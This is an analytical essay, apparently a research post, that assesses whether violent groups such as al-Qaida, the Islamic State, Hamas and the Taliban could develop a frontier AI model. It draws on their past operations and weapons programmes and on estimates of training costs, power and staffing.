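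Whether a group counts as a success or a failure also depends on when the period studied ends. Jones and Libicki used al-Qaida in Iraq as a case study of how military force ends a group. Six years later, its successor ruled Mosul. Conversely, Abrahms counted the Tamil Tigers as a success, but the Sri Lankan army destroyed them in 2009.

In the same roundtable, the historian John Schindler argued that some apparent blunders were the work of infiltrators. He cited extensive evidence that agents of Algerian military intelligence, some of them commanders of the Armed Islamic Group, arranged massacres to discredit the group. If so, some of the group's apparent planning failures were successful government operations. An AI project would still look just as hard, since a group that infiltrators can turn against itself would struggle to protect years of research.

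These objections do not undermine the political findings, but they weaken the inference that groups which failed politically had planned poorly. Large operations that groups prepared over a long period are a more direct test of planning.

### Four large operations

Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks of September 2001, proposed them to Osama bin Laden in 1996. According to the US commission that investigated the attacks, bin Laden approved the plan in late 1998 or early 1999, so preparation took about two and a half years. Nineteen men carried it out with help from a few organisers. Gwern reports that bin Laden later said it had cost $500,000, and the commission estimated $400,000 to $500,000.

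Al-Qaida kept the plan secret by telling most participants very little until late in the plot. Even so, American agencies had several pieces of information about it, and the FBI had one al-Qaida trainee in custody by August. The Taliban, who then governed Afghanistan, gave al-Qaida shelter, but the commission found no evidence that any foreign government had paid for the attacks.

The 11 September attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. Within three months al-Qaida had lost its Afghan base. Abrahms records limited success on one of the group's four objectives and failure on the other three. Al-Qaida had planned the operation well but misjudged the response. It never carried out another attack on that scale, whereas an AI developer has to succeed at one difficult step after another.

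The Islamic State took longer to prepare and needed many more people. It grew out of al-Qaida in Iraq, which declared an Islamic state in 2006 and was nearly destroyed in 2010. That year, the American commander in Iraq said his forces and their allies had killed or captured 34 of the group's top 42 leaders in about three months. In 2014 the Islamic State took Mosul, and the CIA estimated that it had 20,000 to 31,500 fighters. At its height it ruled about eight million people in Iraq and Syria.

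The group taxed the population, sold oil and seized property. Researchers at King's College London and the accountancy firm EY estimated its income at up to $1.9 billion in 2014, falling to at most $870 million in 2016. It had no state sponsor, but it captured a great deal of equipment, recruited officers from Saddam Hussein's old army, and kept much of the existing civil service at work. For about a year, the Iraqi government continued to pay public employees in Mosul, and the group took a share of their wages.

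The Islamic State could not keep such an undertaking secret, and did not try. A coalition led by the United States began bombing it in 2014, and local forces took its last village in March 2019. During its three years of rule in Mosul, it ran courts, tax offices and weapons workshops, which shows that some violent groups can run a complex organisation.

Hamas, which had governed Gaza since 2007, prepared its October 2023 attack for at least 21 months. The New York Times obtained minutes of ten planning meetings held from January 2022 to August 2023. The leaders first intended to attack in the autumn of 2022, then waited while they tried to persuade Iran and Hezbollah to join. The Israeli army later estimated that about 5,000 people crossed from Gaza on the day of the attack, not all of them members of Hamas.

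Nobody has published a reliable figure for the cost of the attack. The US State Department had estimated that Iran gave Palestinian armed groups, including Hamas, up to $100 million a year. Hamas told only a few leaders the date of the attack, and it stayed out of smaller clashes with Israel to make it seem that it did not want a war.

The New York Times reported that Israeli officials had obtained a version of Hamas's plan for the October 7 attack more than a year earlier and dismissed it as beyond the group's ability. Their mistake is a reason to be cautious about dismissing what a group is preparing because the group seems too weak. But the officials underestimated how well Hamas could do something it already knew how to do, whereas training a frontier model would require a violent group to do something that none has done on any scale.

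The attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. Israel's response killed most of Hamas's senior leaders and devastated Gaza, where the health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of 2025. Several Western governments recognised a Palestinian state in 2025, but Hamas was no closer to ruling one.

The Taliban lost power in Afghanistan in late 2001 and returned to Kabul on 15 August 2021, after almost twenty years. United Nations monitors estimated in 2021 that they had between 58,000 and 100,000 fighters and a yearly income of $300 million to $1.6 billion, much of it from drugs, mining and taxes. The range is wide because outsiders know little about such groups' money. Their leaders lived for years in Pakistan, out of reach of most American operations.

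The Taliban hid the death of their founder, Mullah Omar, for two years and kept issuing statements in his name. They also ran courts and appointed governors in areas they did not fully control, and they negotiated the surrender of local officials before the final offensive. The offensive succeeded quickly because American forces were leaving and the Afghan army was collapsing, but the Taliban had kept a large organisation together long enough to use the opportunity.

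### What carries over to an AI project

The table sets the four operations beside the training of a frontier model.

| | Preparation | People | Money | Secrecy | Outside help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 attacks | About 2½ years from approval | 19 attackers and a few organisers | $400,000–500,000 | Mostly kept | Shelter from the Taliban | Mass killing, then loss of the Afghan base |
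| Islamic State's rule | About 8 years from its first declared state | 20,000–31,500 fighters in 2014 | Up to $1.9 billion a year | None once it held cities | Captured equipment and an existing civil service | Lost all its territory by 2019 |
| Hamas's attack | At least 21 months | About 5,000 crossed, not all members | Cost unknown; yearly support from Iran | Date kept secret, but Israel had a plan | Money and weapons from Iran | Mass killing, then a devastating war |
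| Taliban's return | Almost 20 years | 58,000–100,000 fighters | $300 million–1.6 billion a year | Leaders hidden, campaign in the open | Refuge in Pakistan | Regained the government |
| Training a frontier model | Years to build a team, then weeks or months of training | A large specialised staff | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Hard to keep at this scale | Suppliers of chips, buildings and power | A model that is ordinary within about a year |

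These groups have shown patience more clearly than any other ability. All four operations took longer than a training run, and the Islamic State and the Taliban both recovered from near-defeat. Some violent groups can therefore stick to a long plan.

Patience would help less in developing AI, however, because the leading companies would keep improving their models in the meantime. The Taliban, by contrast, could win by waiting, since each year of war made the United States more eager to leave.

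Al-Qaida and Hamas both kept plans secret by telling very few people, and a group could hide its interest in AI in the same way. It would find it harder to keep its engineers from knowing what they were building, because they need to compare results and find each other's mistakes.

The ability to raise money is the strongest point against the capability argument. On paper, the Islamic State in 2014 and the Taliban before 2021 both had enough income to pay for a frontier training run at today's prices. The CIA estimated that al-Qaida spent about $30 million a year before September 2001, a small fraction of what a leading model costs. Lack of money therefore rules out most violent groups, but perhaps not the richest.

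The Islamic State could not have spent all of its income on AI, though, because it had to pay fighters and run cities. Both groups also took much of their money as cash or local taxes. Banks, chip makers and customs officers have ways to stop a terrorist group from spending hundreds of millions of dollars on advanced chips. They are much less likely to notice small purchases, which were enough for the September 2001 attacks.

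Research is unlike the work in the four operations. Planners of an attack combine people, equipment and methods that already exist, and can rehearse until everyone knows their part. Model developers often do not know in advance which method will work, so they run many experiments, most of which disappoint. They also need staff who will tell their superiors that an expensive idea has failed. The Islamic State adapted commercial drones and built car bombs on a large scale, but this was engineering with familiar parts.

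A violent group would also find it hard to keep the right people. Al-Qaida in Iraq spent most of its money on personnel, including payments to the families of dead and imprisoned members, according to financial records in a 2010 RAND study that Gwern discusses. Even counting those payments, members gave up at least half of what they would otherwise have earned in their lives, and an experienced AI engineer would give up far more.

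Friendship might keep some AI engineers in a group. Colombian insurgents who stayed until their groups disbanded did so for shared beliefs, a feeling of importance and practical needs, but also because they had few other options, whereas AI engineers have many.

Strong commitment can fade once members have other options. A senior figure in the Palestinian movement Fatah told the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman how its leaders had closed down Black September, their most dedicated unit, in the 1970s. They introduced the men to young women and offered them money, flats and peaceful jobs if they married. He said they all settled down, and none would then risk a trip abroad. This is one man's account of his own success, but it agrees with the evidence that many members want close ties to other people and will accept them outside the group.

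Forcing researchers to work is a poor substitute for recruiting willing ones. The Islamic State kept some doctors at work by threatening to seize the property of those who fled, and a doctor's absence is usually easy to notice. Leaders without technical knowledge would find it much harder to tell whether a captive researcher was working well, working slowly or deliberately causing damage.

The sharpest difference is that a frontier training run needs a fixed site, with a large building, cooling and steady electricity for its chips. Hamas is the best evidence that a group can build on a large scale under close surveillance. Israeli officials estimated in early 2024 that its tunnels under Gaza ran for 350 to 450 miles. But Hamas dug them a section at a time with simple tools and common materials, and could keep using the rest if it lost one section. A data centre depends on imported equipment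 and gives off a lot of heat, and a single strike on its power supply would stop the work.

The Islamic State learned how vulnerable fixed assets are when coalition aircraft destroyed its oil installations and, in January 2016, a building in Mosul where it stored cash. Of the four groups, only the Taliban now control a country in which they could build openly. Taking power meant they were no longer a non-state actor, and they are still badly placed to develop AI. Afghanistan imports most of its electricity, many of its educated people have left, and in December 2022 the Taliban barred women from its universities.

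## Weapons programmes run by violent groups

A few violent groups have tried to make something they did not know how to make, usually a weapon they could not buy. These programmes are the nearest precedent for a violent group developing AI, because they needed scientists, equipment, money and leaders willing to wait for results. Three well-documented cases are Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological weapons, al-Qaida's biological weapons, and the Islamic State's drones and car bombs. The Islamic State, which mostly adapted things anyone could buy, had more success than the two groups that attempted laboratory science.

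### Aum Shinrikyo's laboratories

Japanese investigators concentrated on the cult's chemical weapons, because those had killed people, and for years outsiders knew little about its biological programme. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) interviewed former leaders, some of them on death row, and filled much of the gap with *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the think tank CNAS. Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of the study, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

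The cult began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It controlled about two dozen properties there and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Far fewer members worked on weapons. About a dozen members of the inner circle around the leader, Shoko Asahara, carried out the attacks and killings. Ordinary members helped staff the production buildings, probably often without knowing what the buildings were for. Each crime tied the inner circle more closely to the group, since anyone who left might face prosecution.

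Aum was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It began its biological work around the time of its election defeat in 1990. That autumn it dismantled the facilities because it expected a police raid after the arrest of three leaders over a land purchase. It resumed the work in 1992 and failed again in 1993. It then turned to chemical weapons, which it had pursued in parallel, and used them on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

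The head of Aum's biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work on viruses. Another senior member was a medical doctor. The head had not learned to work with bacteria, which is a separate skill, so this expertise was less relevant than it looked. Danzig, quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), said such work needs a "hands-on feel". He thought chemistry depended less on it, which fits Aum's better results in chemistry.

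Asahara's leadership made the shortage of skill worse. He seems to have restarted the biological programme in 1992 on a whim, and his followers spent time on ideas from science fiction. Several searched Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia for writings about earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied Aum's nuclear and chemical projects, found that its wealth did not make up for unchecked fantasy, self-imposed ideological limits and capricious leaders.

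The cult also ignored its own test results. Twice it began large-scale production without evidence that it had an effective agent. In 1990 its product had no effect on mice, but members still used it in attacks. As far as anyone knows, the biological attacks harmed nobody, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. Asahara decided that Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

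Bleek thinks Aum would have failed even if it had overcome the obstacle that probably stopped it, because it would then have faced several others. But he blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a future group may be less inept. He also notes that the cult kept trying after repeated failures.

Police attention interrupted Aum's work in 1990 but did not end the programme. Japanese law gave religious organisations some protection from state interference. When neighbours complained about one of the cult's buildings in 1993, police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. A wealthy group with legal protection may therefore be able to run a sizeable project for years before the authorities understand what it is.

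### Al-Qaida's search for a specialist

Al-Qaida attempted similar work with far less money. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reconstruct its anthrax programme in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, using captured documents and interviews with intelligence officers. Ayman al-Zawahiri and the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif, started the programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, at most about 1% of what the group spent on the September 2001 attacks.

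Zawahiri wrote to Atif that they had become aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept expressing concern about them. He had read some of the scientific literature and concluded that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed.

Their first specialist was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. He travelled in Europe and wrote back to complain about the lack of money and explain why he had achieved so little. Zawahiri, unhappy with his results and his attitude, dismissed him in 2000.

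Al-Qaida found his successor, Yazid Sufaat, through Jemaah Islamiyah, an allied group in Southeast Asia. Sufaat was a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree from a university in California. Outside his scientific work, he let two of the future September 11 hijackers use his flat and took part in a plot to bomb churches in Indonesia.

When the United States and its allies attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, al-Qaida had to abandon its laboratory in Kandahar. Sufaat tried to restart the work in Indonesia and asked an acquaintance's relative at a scientific institute for help, but the relative refused. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December. The programme had lasted about two and a half years, relied on one scientist at a time and produced no weapon.

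Some specialists think this account makes al-Qaida look weaker than it was. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen led the US government's efforts after September 2001 to find out whether the group had weapons of mass destruction. His paper *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* describes its approach as "long-term, persistent and systematic". Zawahiri ran the biological project himself and kept it secret from the organisation's lower levels, much as Khalid Sheikh Mohammed ran the September 11 plot. Mowatt-Larssen also thinks the leaders were patient enough to reject easier weapons. Zawahiri once cancelled an attack on the New York subway because he wanted "something better".

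Harmouch (2026), writing in *The Washington Quarterly*, says that Ahmed and Sufaat had set up a laboratory and obtained the material they needed, and that only the American invasion stopped them. Pita and Gunaratna report that Ahmed had failed to obtain the material, so the sources disagree about how far the work had got. An official US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was more advanced than intelligence agencies had first thought.

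Both views can be partly right. Al-Qaida's leaders gave the project their personal attention and were ready to wait years for results, but they gave it very little else. According to Harmouch, the group had paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, several hundred times the laboratory's starting budget. On those figures, its leaders were willing to spend far more to buy a finished ingredient than on research. They may have raised the laboratory's budget later, and the invasion ended the work before anyone could know whether Sufaat would succeed.

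### The Islamic State's factories and drones

The Islamic State had land, tax income and a large workforce, and it used them to manufacture weapons. HSToday reports that one of the group's planning documents called for factories that would end its dependence on arms dealers. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, sent investigators into eastern Mosul with Iraqi forces early in the battle for the city. They found that the group was producing weapons on an industrial scale, with output in the tens of thousands.

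The Cipher Brief's *ISIS Is Producing Weapons Like an Industrial State* describes the group's weapons production as bureaucratic and centrally controlled, with quality checks, stock records and production forecasts. The investigators also concluded that ISIS's own research and development drove this production. Aum Shinrikyo had large buildings but no working quality control.

The Islamic State relied on buying equipment for its drone programme. VICE's *How the Islamic State Gets Its Drones* describes an investigation by Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center, who found that two Bangladeshi brothers had apparently shaped the programme through companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. Davis reports in *ISIL's Drone Procurement Network* that the group was at one point spending "thousands of dollars a month" on drone equipment. The Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines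 New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* introduces 21 internal documents about the programme, recovered in Mosul, on matters such as management and purchasing.

In October 2016 one of the group's drones killed two Kurdish soldiers. By January 2017 the group had released a video of nearly a dozen attacks from the air, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. The head of US Special Operations Command later said that 70 drones had flown in one 24-hour period early that year and had nearly halted the Iraqi advance.

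Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, stress that the Islamic State did this without a state sponsor, and describe how it improved its car bombs by trial and error in Iraq and Syria. The group used drones inventively, but drones already existed, and it could see on the battlefield whether a change had worked.

### Why groups copy more than they invent

In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Audrey Kurth Cronin explains the difference between these results by whether the technology was closed or open. Nuclear weapons and radar were closed for most of the twentieth century. They were expensive and hard to develop, and governments kept them secret, so a small elite could control who had them. Open technologies spread through ordinary trade, and hobbyists and consumers use them as well as professionals. Dynamite was one, and Cronin thinks it helped start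 modern terrorism in the nineteenth century.

According to Broekaert and Clarke's summary of Cronin's theory, violent extremists usually adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to get, easy to carry and hide, simple to use and sold ready-made. Consumer drones meet most of these conditions, while Aum's biological weapons and al-Qaida's laboratory met few. Cronin argues that open technology is gradually changing what groups attempt, because they can now do things that once required a national army.

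Manufacturers usually make the improvements to an open technology. Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, found a common pattern in how violent groups took up social media and drones. A group tries a new consumer product early and mostly does badly with it. The companies selling it then improve it for their customers, which also helps the group. The group's success rate rises sharply, and companies and governments respond with countermeasures.

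The group thus gets years of research and development almost free. This work can come from soldiers as well as companies. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon*, Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argue that advances in drones during the war in Ukraine are making them easier for other groups to use.

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues warn that not every group follows this pattern. Some never get past early failure, and others succeed at the first attempt. Both case studies also cover technologies that violent groups eventually used effectively, so they are a poor guide to how often groups try a technology and give up.

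Copying also has limits, because instructions and equipment do not provide skill. Broekaert and Clarke cite Brian Jackson, who argues that successful innovation takes tacit knowledge as well as the explicit knowledge a manual can contain. They also cite Michael Kenney, who considers practical experience far more valuable to a violent group than abstract technical knowledge, and finds that groups therefore prefer to learn by doing.

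The Islamic State's car bombs became worse and killed fewer people towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017. Broekaert and Clarke attribute this mainly to the deaths of so many skilled engineers, whose replacements lacked their know-how. The group still had its designs and its reasons for building the bombs, but it was also losing territory and supplies, so the deaths may not account for the whole decline.

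A group with money and a suitable technology must also be able to reorganise itself to use them. Michael Horowitz, who studied why some groups took up suicide attacks and others did not, emphasises a group's capacity to change and its links with other innovating groups. Al-Qaida's second scientist came to it through such a link. A group with few allies would have to find specialists through its own members, which takes longer and exposes it to more strangers.

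Some violent groups invent things. *Designing Danger* (Rivinius, 2016) reports on Gary Ackerman's comparison of case studies of complex engineering by such groups. Ackerman, who later co-wrote *Existential Terrorism*, credited some of them with "genuinely impressive feats of engineering". Groups were most likely to attempt such work when their circumstances had changed, their existing technology was inadequate and they could not get what they needed from anyone else. These conditions arguably applied to the Provisional IRA, the Colombian insurgents of the FARC and the Mexican cartel Los Zetas.

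By this reasoning, violent groups have little incentive to train their own advanced AI model while they can download a good one. The incentive would grow if developers stopped releasing their models' weights, but training would not become cheaper.

### How many militants are engineers

The capability argument also assumes that violent groups lack technical talent, but a well-known finding seems to contradict this. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They found educational information for 284 of them, of whom 196 had attended university. Of the 178 whose subject they could identify, 78 had studied engineering and 34 had taken Islamic studies, the next most common subject.

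In the countries these people came from, about 18% of male students studied engineering. At that rate, a group of 178 would include about 32 engineers, but this one had 78, roughly two and a half times as many. Gambetta and Hertog report a larger figure because they compare the odds, which were 78 engineers to 100 other graduates in their sample and about 22 to 100 among male students. The first ratio is about three and a half times the second.

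The pattern also appeared in a sample of 265 Islamist extremists in Western countries. Few of them had been to university, but 13 of the 22 whose degree subject was known had studied engineering. Gambetta and Hertog later expanded the research into a book, *Engineers of Jihad*. According to Cherif (2016), it covers 497 radicals from Muslim countries and 344 who were born or grew up in the West.

The samples have gaps, and they may overrepresent educated people because news reports and court records are more likely to name leaders, who are probably better educated than ordinary fighters. But even if everyone whose education was unknown had left school early, 196 of the 404 would still have been to university. Violent Islamist groups therefore attract educated people as well as uneducated ones.

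Gambetta and Hertog reject the explanation that the groups recruit engineers for technical work. In an interview with Good Authority, they said engineers were no more likely than other graduates to have technical roles such as bomb-making or communications. Of the engineers whose role they could identify, 15% made bombs. They doubt that a university course makes somebody better at making bombs than a car mechanic or a former soldier. Left-wing groups in Europe, Japan and the Americas fought violent campaigns with almost no engineers.

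Gambetta and Hertog think engineers join for two other reasons. In many Muslim countries, engineering attracts ambitious students, who become bitter when there are no suitable jobs for them. Engineering graduates are also more likely to strongly want order and clear answers, which radical Islamist and far-right movements promise to provide. Evidence from Saudi Arabia supports the explanation about jobs. Engineers there have had good prospects, and only 2 of the 20 Saudi militants with a known degree subject were engineers.

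If frustrated ambition is a large part of the cause, experienced AI engineers should be less likely to join, because companies compete to hire them. The militants in the sample who had been to university had a median birth year of 1968, so most of them finished their studies long before anyone trained a large language model. An engineering degree may make it easier to learn how to develop advanced AI, but it does not provide experience of doing so.

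### Engineers without a research organisation

Ackerman's comparison suggests that a violent group needs more than qualified people. He proposed that the groups most likely to attempt and complete complex engineering take risks, commit substantial resources for a long time, have a specialised research unit in a fairly safe place, persist after setbacks, and have the necessary expertise or can easily get it. These five traits are hypotheses from a small set of cases, but they are useful for comparing the three programmes.

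| | Aum Shinrikyo | Al-Qaida | Islamic State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks | High | High | High |
| Resources over time | Millions of dollars, with interruptions, from 1990 to 1995 | A few thousand dollars at the start; about 2½ years | Factories and steady purchases while it held territory |
| Research unit in a safe place | Its own buildings, with some legal protection | One laboratory, lost in 2001 | Workshops in cities it ruled, until it lost them |
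| Persistence | High, but with frequent changes of plan | Moderate; replaced its scientist and tried to restart | High; improved designs by trial and error |
| Expertise | Educated members without the right practical skills | One scientist at a time | Skilled builders until many of them died |

Aum did well on most of these measures and still failed to develop biological weapons. Part of the reason is a factor missing from Ackerman's list, which is whether leaders accept bad news. Aum's scientists worked for a man who believed he could foresee the end of the world, and some of his followers had died for opposing him or trying to leave. They had good reason not to report that his project had failed.

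The Islamic State came closest to a proper research organisation. It kept records, set standards and could learn from the battlefield. But it worked on products whose basic design was settled, and it depended on holding territory. Governments usually keep control of their territory, so they can protect a scientific programme for much longer, as North Korea did while it developed nuclear weapons.

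Engineers are therefore necessary, and some violent groups already have them. None of these three groups had engineers, steady money, a safe site and leaders who respected results all at once for long enough to make an original technical advance. Three cases are too few to show that no group could. They are also only the cases that investigators discovered, and a group that kept its programme secret might have done better.

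### What is different about AI

Skill is much less of an obstacle to using an AI model than it was to making a biological weapon. The Islamic State's car bombs got worse after the people who made them died in Mosul, but an AI model works just as well after its makers are gone, and it can be copied for any number of cells. A group that wanted to improve the model would still need people with practical experience, and losing them would hurt it as it hurt the Islamic State.

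AI experiments are also safer than weapons experiments, because a failed test does not poison the staff or lead neighbours to call the police. Somebody who adapts a small model can find out within minutes whether it does what they wanted, whereas Aum produced material in bulk without knowing whether it was any use. Quick results would help a group to learn by doing, as Kenney describes, if its leaders paid attention to them.

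Software also does not need dangerous materials. Aum avoided ordinary scientific suppliers because it feared the police could trace its purchases, and this limited its choices. A group that adapts a small open-weight model has few such purchases to hide.

These differences all help a group that adapts an existing model. An open-weight model is a typical open technology by Cronin's criteria. It is free to download, leaves no physical trace, and improves whenever a developer publishes a new version. Manufacturers did most of the research behind the Islamic State's drones, and the Islamic State worked out how to use them. A group can do the same with an open-weight model. Broekaert and Clarke expect the Islamic State's use of AI to follow its earlier habits.

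Training a frontier model is more like Cronin's closed technologies, because it is expensive, requires scarce skills and is done by secretive companies. Experiments at this scale are still harmless but no longer cheap, so a leader as impatient as Asahara could waste a year's budget on one bad decision.

A cult like Aum would have one real advantage, because thousands of obedient members could do some of the post-training work without pay. Many of them would not need to know the purpose of the work, as in Aum's production buildings. But their labour would be of little use without a strong base model.

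The programmes described here cost far less than a single leading AI system, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Aum spent millions on all its unconventional weapons over several years. The Islamic State built its drone fleet on thousands of dollars a month. Even at $10,000 a month, it would have taken more than 4,000 years to spend $500 million.

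## What training an advanced model requires

By a rough estimate, a leading developer now pays about $1 billion for the final training run that produces a finished model. It also pays for earlier experiments, staff, and a site with enough electricity. A violent group would need all of these as well as the money, which might be the easiest to get.

### The cost of a training run

Developers seldom publish the cost of their newest models, so outsiders estimate it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula:

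*cost = total operations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of top speed achieved × 3,600) × hourly price of a chip*

The division gives the number of chip-hours. An H100-class chip, a common industry yardstick, can do 989 trillion operations a second. Denain and Wu assume that it reaches 15% to 35% of that speed in most training and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour.

The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the chips ran at 35% of their top speed, the run would take about 400 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips for five and a half months. Renting them would cost $600 million to $1.2 billion. At 15% of top speed, the cost would be $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion.

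A developer that owns its chips pays less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates, which count only energy and hardware wear. By that measure, the most expensive known training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

These estimates cover only some models, and the newest runs have probably cost more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* that Jeetu Patel, the president of the network equipment maker Cisco, puts the cost of a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion. The site reports elsewhere that the investor Martin Casado gives the same range. Neither man explains what the figure includes, and Cisco sells equipment to data centres.

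Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check. The company spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Denain and Wu found that final runs took between 10% and 23% of research computing at three other companies. If Anthropic's share was similar, its final runs that year cost $400 million to $950 million in total. Its total spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, so the equivalent for 2026 would be $1.6 billion to $3.8 billion, spread across several models. One billion dollars is therefore a reasonable estimate for a single frontier run, though it could be off by a factor of about three in either direction.

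OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic training data and unreleased models. A group that budgeted only for the final run would have to get everything right the first time.

Leading companies now spend far more than any single training run costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Citing the company's share prospectus, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has committed to at least $542 billion of future spending.

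### Chips, electricity, staff and time

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to *Trends in AI*. A single training run does not need a whole site of that size. Poleg estimates in *Frontier training power draw* that the largest known run drew just over 100 megawatts, about twenty times what GPT-3 needed in 2020.

According to the United Nations, all of Gaza had roughly 200 megawatts of electricity for more than two million people before October 2023. To train an advanced model, Hamas would have had to take half of that supply for months. The Islamic State had access to more power from 2014 to 2017, when it held Syria's Tabqa dam, whose turbines could in principle generate about 800 megawatts, but it had no advanced chips to run on it.

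Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At the same rate, a 100-megawatt site would cost $3.8 billion, so a developer with only $1 billion would have to rent computing power. Companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years with the open cooperation of chip makers, power companies and local governments.

Staff are the other large expense. A 2024 study by Epoch AI found that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, hardware for 47% to 67%, and energy for only 2% to 6%. The main difficulty with electricity is therefore getting enough of it in one place.

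Anthropic has a staff of around 3,000, judging from its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and a May 2026 Epoch AI estimate that it earned roughly $14 million per employee. Many of these employees sell or support products, jobs that would not exist in a violent group.

Part of the technical staff's work is to keep the training run going. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that over 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Engineers had built software that restarted the run automatically after most of these failures. A team without that experience would lose much of the chip time it had paid for.

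### What DeepSeek and other small developers spent

The best-known evidence that a small team can train an advanced model cheaply comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as leading American models of that year. Its technical report gives the training cost as $5.6 million, based on 2,048 chips running for a little under two months at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour.

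DeepSeek stated in the same report that this sum left out its earlier research and experiments. It also left out the price of the chips, which the company owned rather than rented, and salaries. The report lists about 200 contributors. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. A 2025 paper in *Nature* gives a smaller figure, $294,000, which covers only the further training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1.

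The training run would cost $5.6 million for a second team that already had DeepSeek's methods, code, data, engineers and access to suitable chips. A violent group could probably raise that much money, but it has none of those other resources.

Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu report that over about a year MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. Their final runs cost roughly $32 million and $27 million, respectively. MiniMax rented all of its research computing from cloud companies, so a developer does not need its own data centre.

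According to Anthropic, MiniMax also collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the leaders can skip many experiments because the leaders have already found out what works. MiniMax put a larger share of its spending into final training runs than OpenAI did, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether Denain and Wu are right.

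These companies are the most useful comparison for a violent group. By their figures, building a competent model some way behind the frontier cost $150 million to $200 million a year in computing and required experienced staff who could work openly.

### What violent groups could pay

Groups other than the Islamic State and the Taliban have also had incomes on this scale. A US Treasury official said in 2018 that Iran was giving Hezbollah more than $700 million a year, and the Treasury has estimated the income of the Somali insurgent group al-Shabaab at over $100 million. The table compares these estimates with a $1 billion training run and with what some of the groups spent on technical projects.

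| Group | Estimated yearly income | Years of total income needed for $1 billion | Known spending on technical projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2014 | Up to $1.9 billion | At least 0.5 | Thousands of dollars a month on drones, at one point |
| Taliban, before 2021 | $300 million–1.6 billion | 0.6–3.3 | No reliable figure |
| Hezbollah, 2018 | Over $700 million from Iran | Up to 1.4 | No reliable figure |
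| Al-Shabaab | Over $100 million | Up to 10 | No reliable figure |
| Al-Qaida, before 2001 | About $30 million | 33 | $1.5 million for uranium; $2,000–4,000 to start a laboratory |

Most of this income was already committed, so the last column is a better guide to what a group might spend on AI. Al-Qaida's uranium purchase came to about 5% of a year's spending. If the Islamic State had spent the same share of its income on AI in its best year, it would have had $95 million, slightly less than MiniMax spent on research computing in a year.

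### How long a group would have to wait

A group that cannot afford today's frontier model could wait until a model of the same ability costs less to train. Let *X* be the cost now, *B* the group's budget, and *k* the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years the cost is *X*/*k*<sup>*t*</sup>. Setting this equal to *B* and solving for *t* gives the wait:

*t* = ln(*X*/*B*) ÷ ln(*k*)

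If *X* is $1 billion, *B* is $10 million and *k* is 3, the wait is ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years. The $10 million budget is only an illustration, but there is more evidence for the other two inputs.

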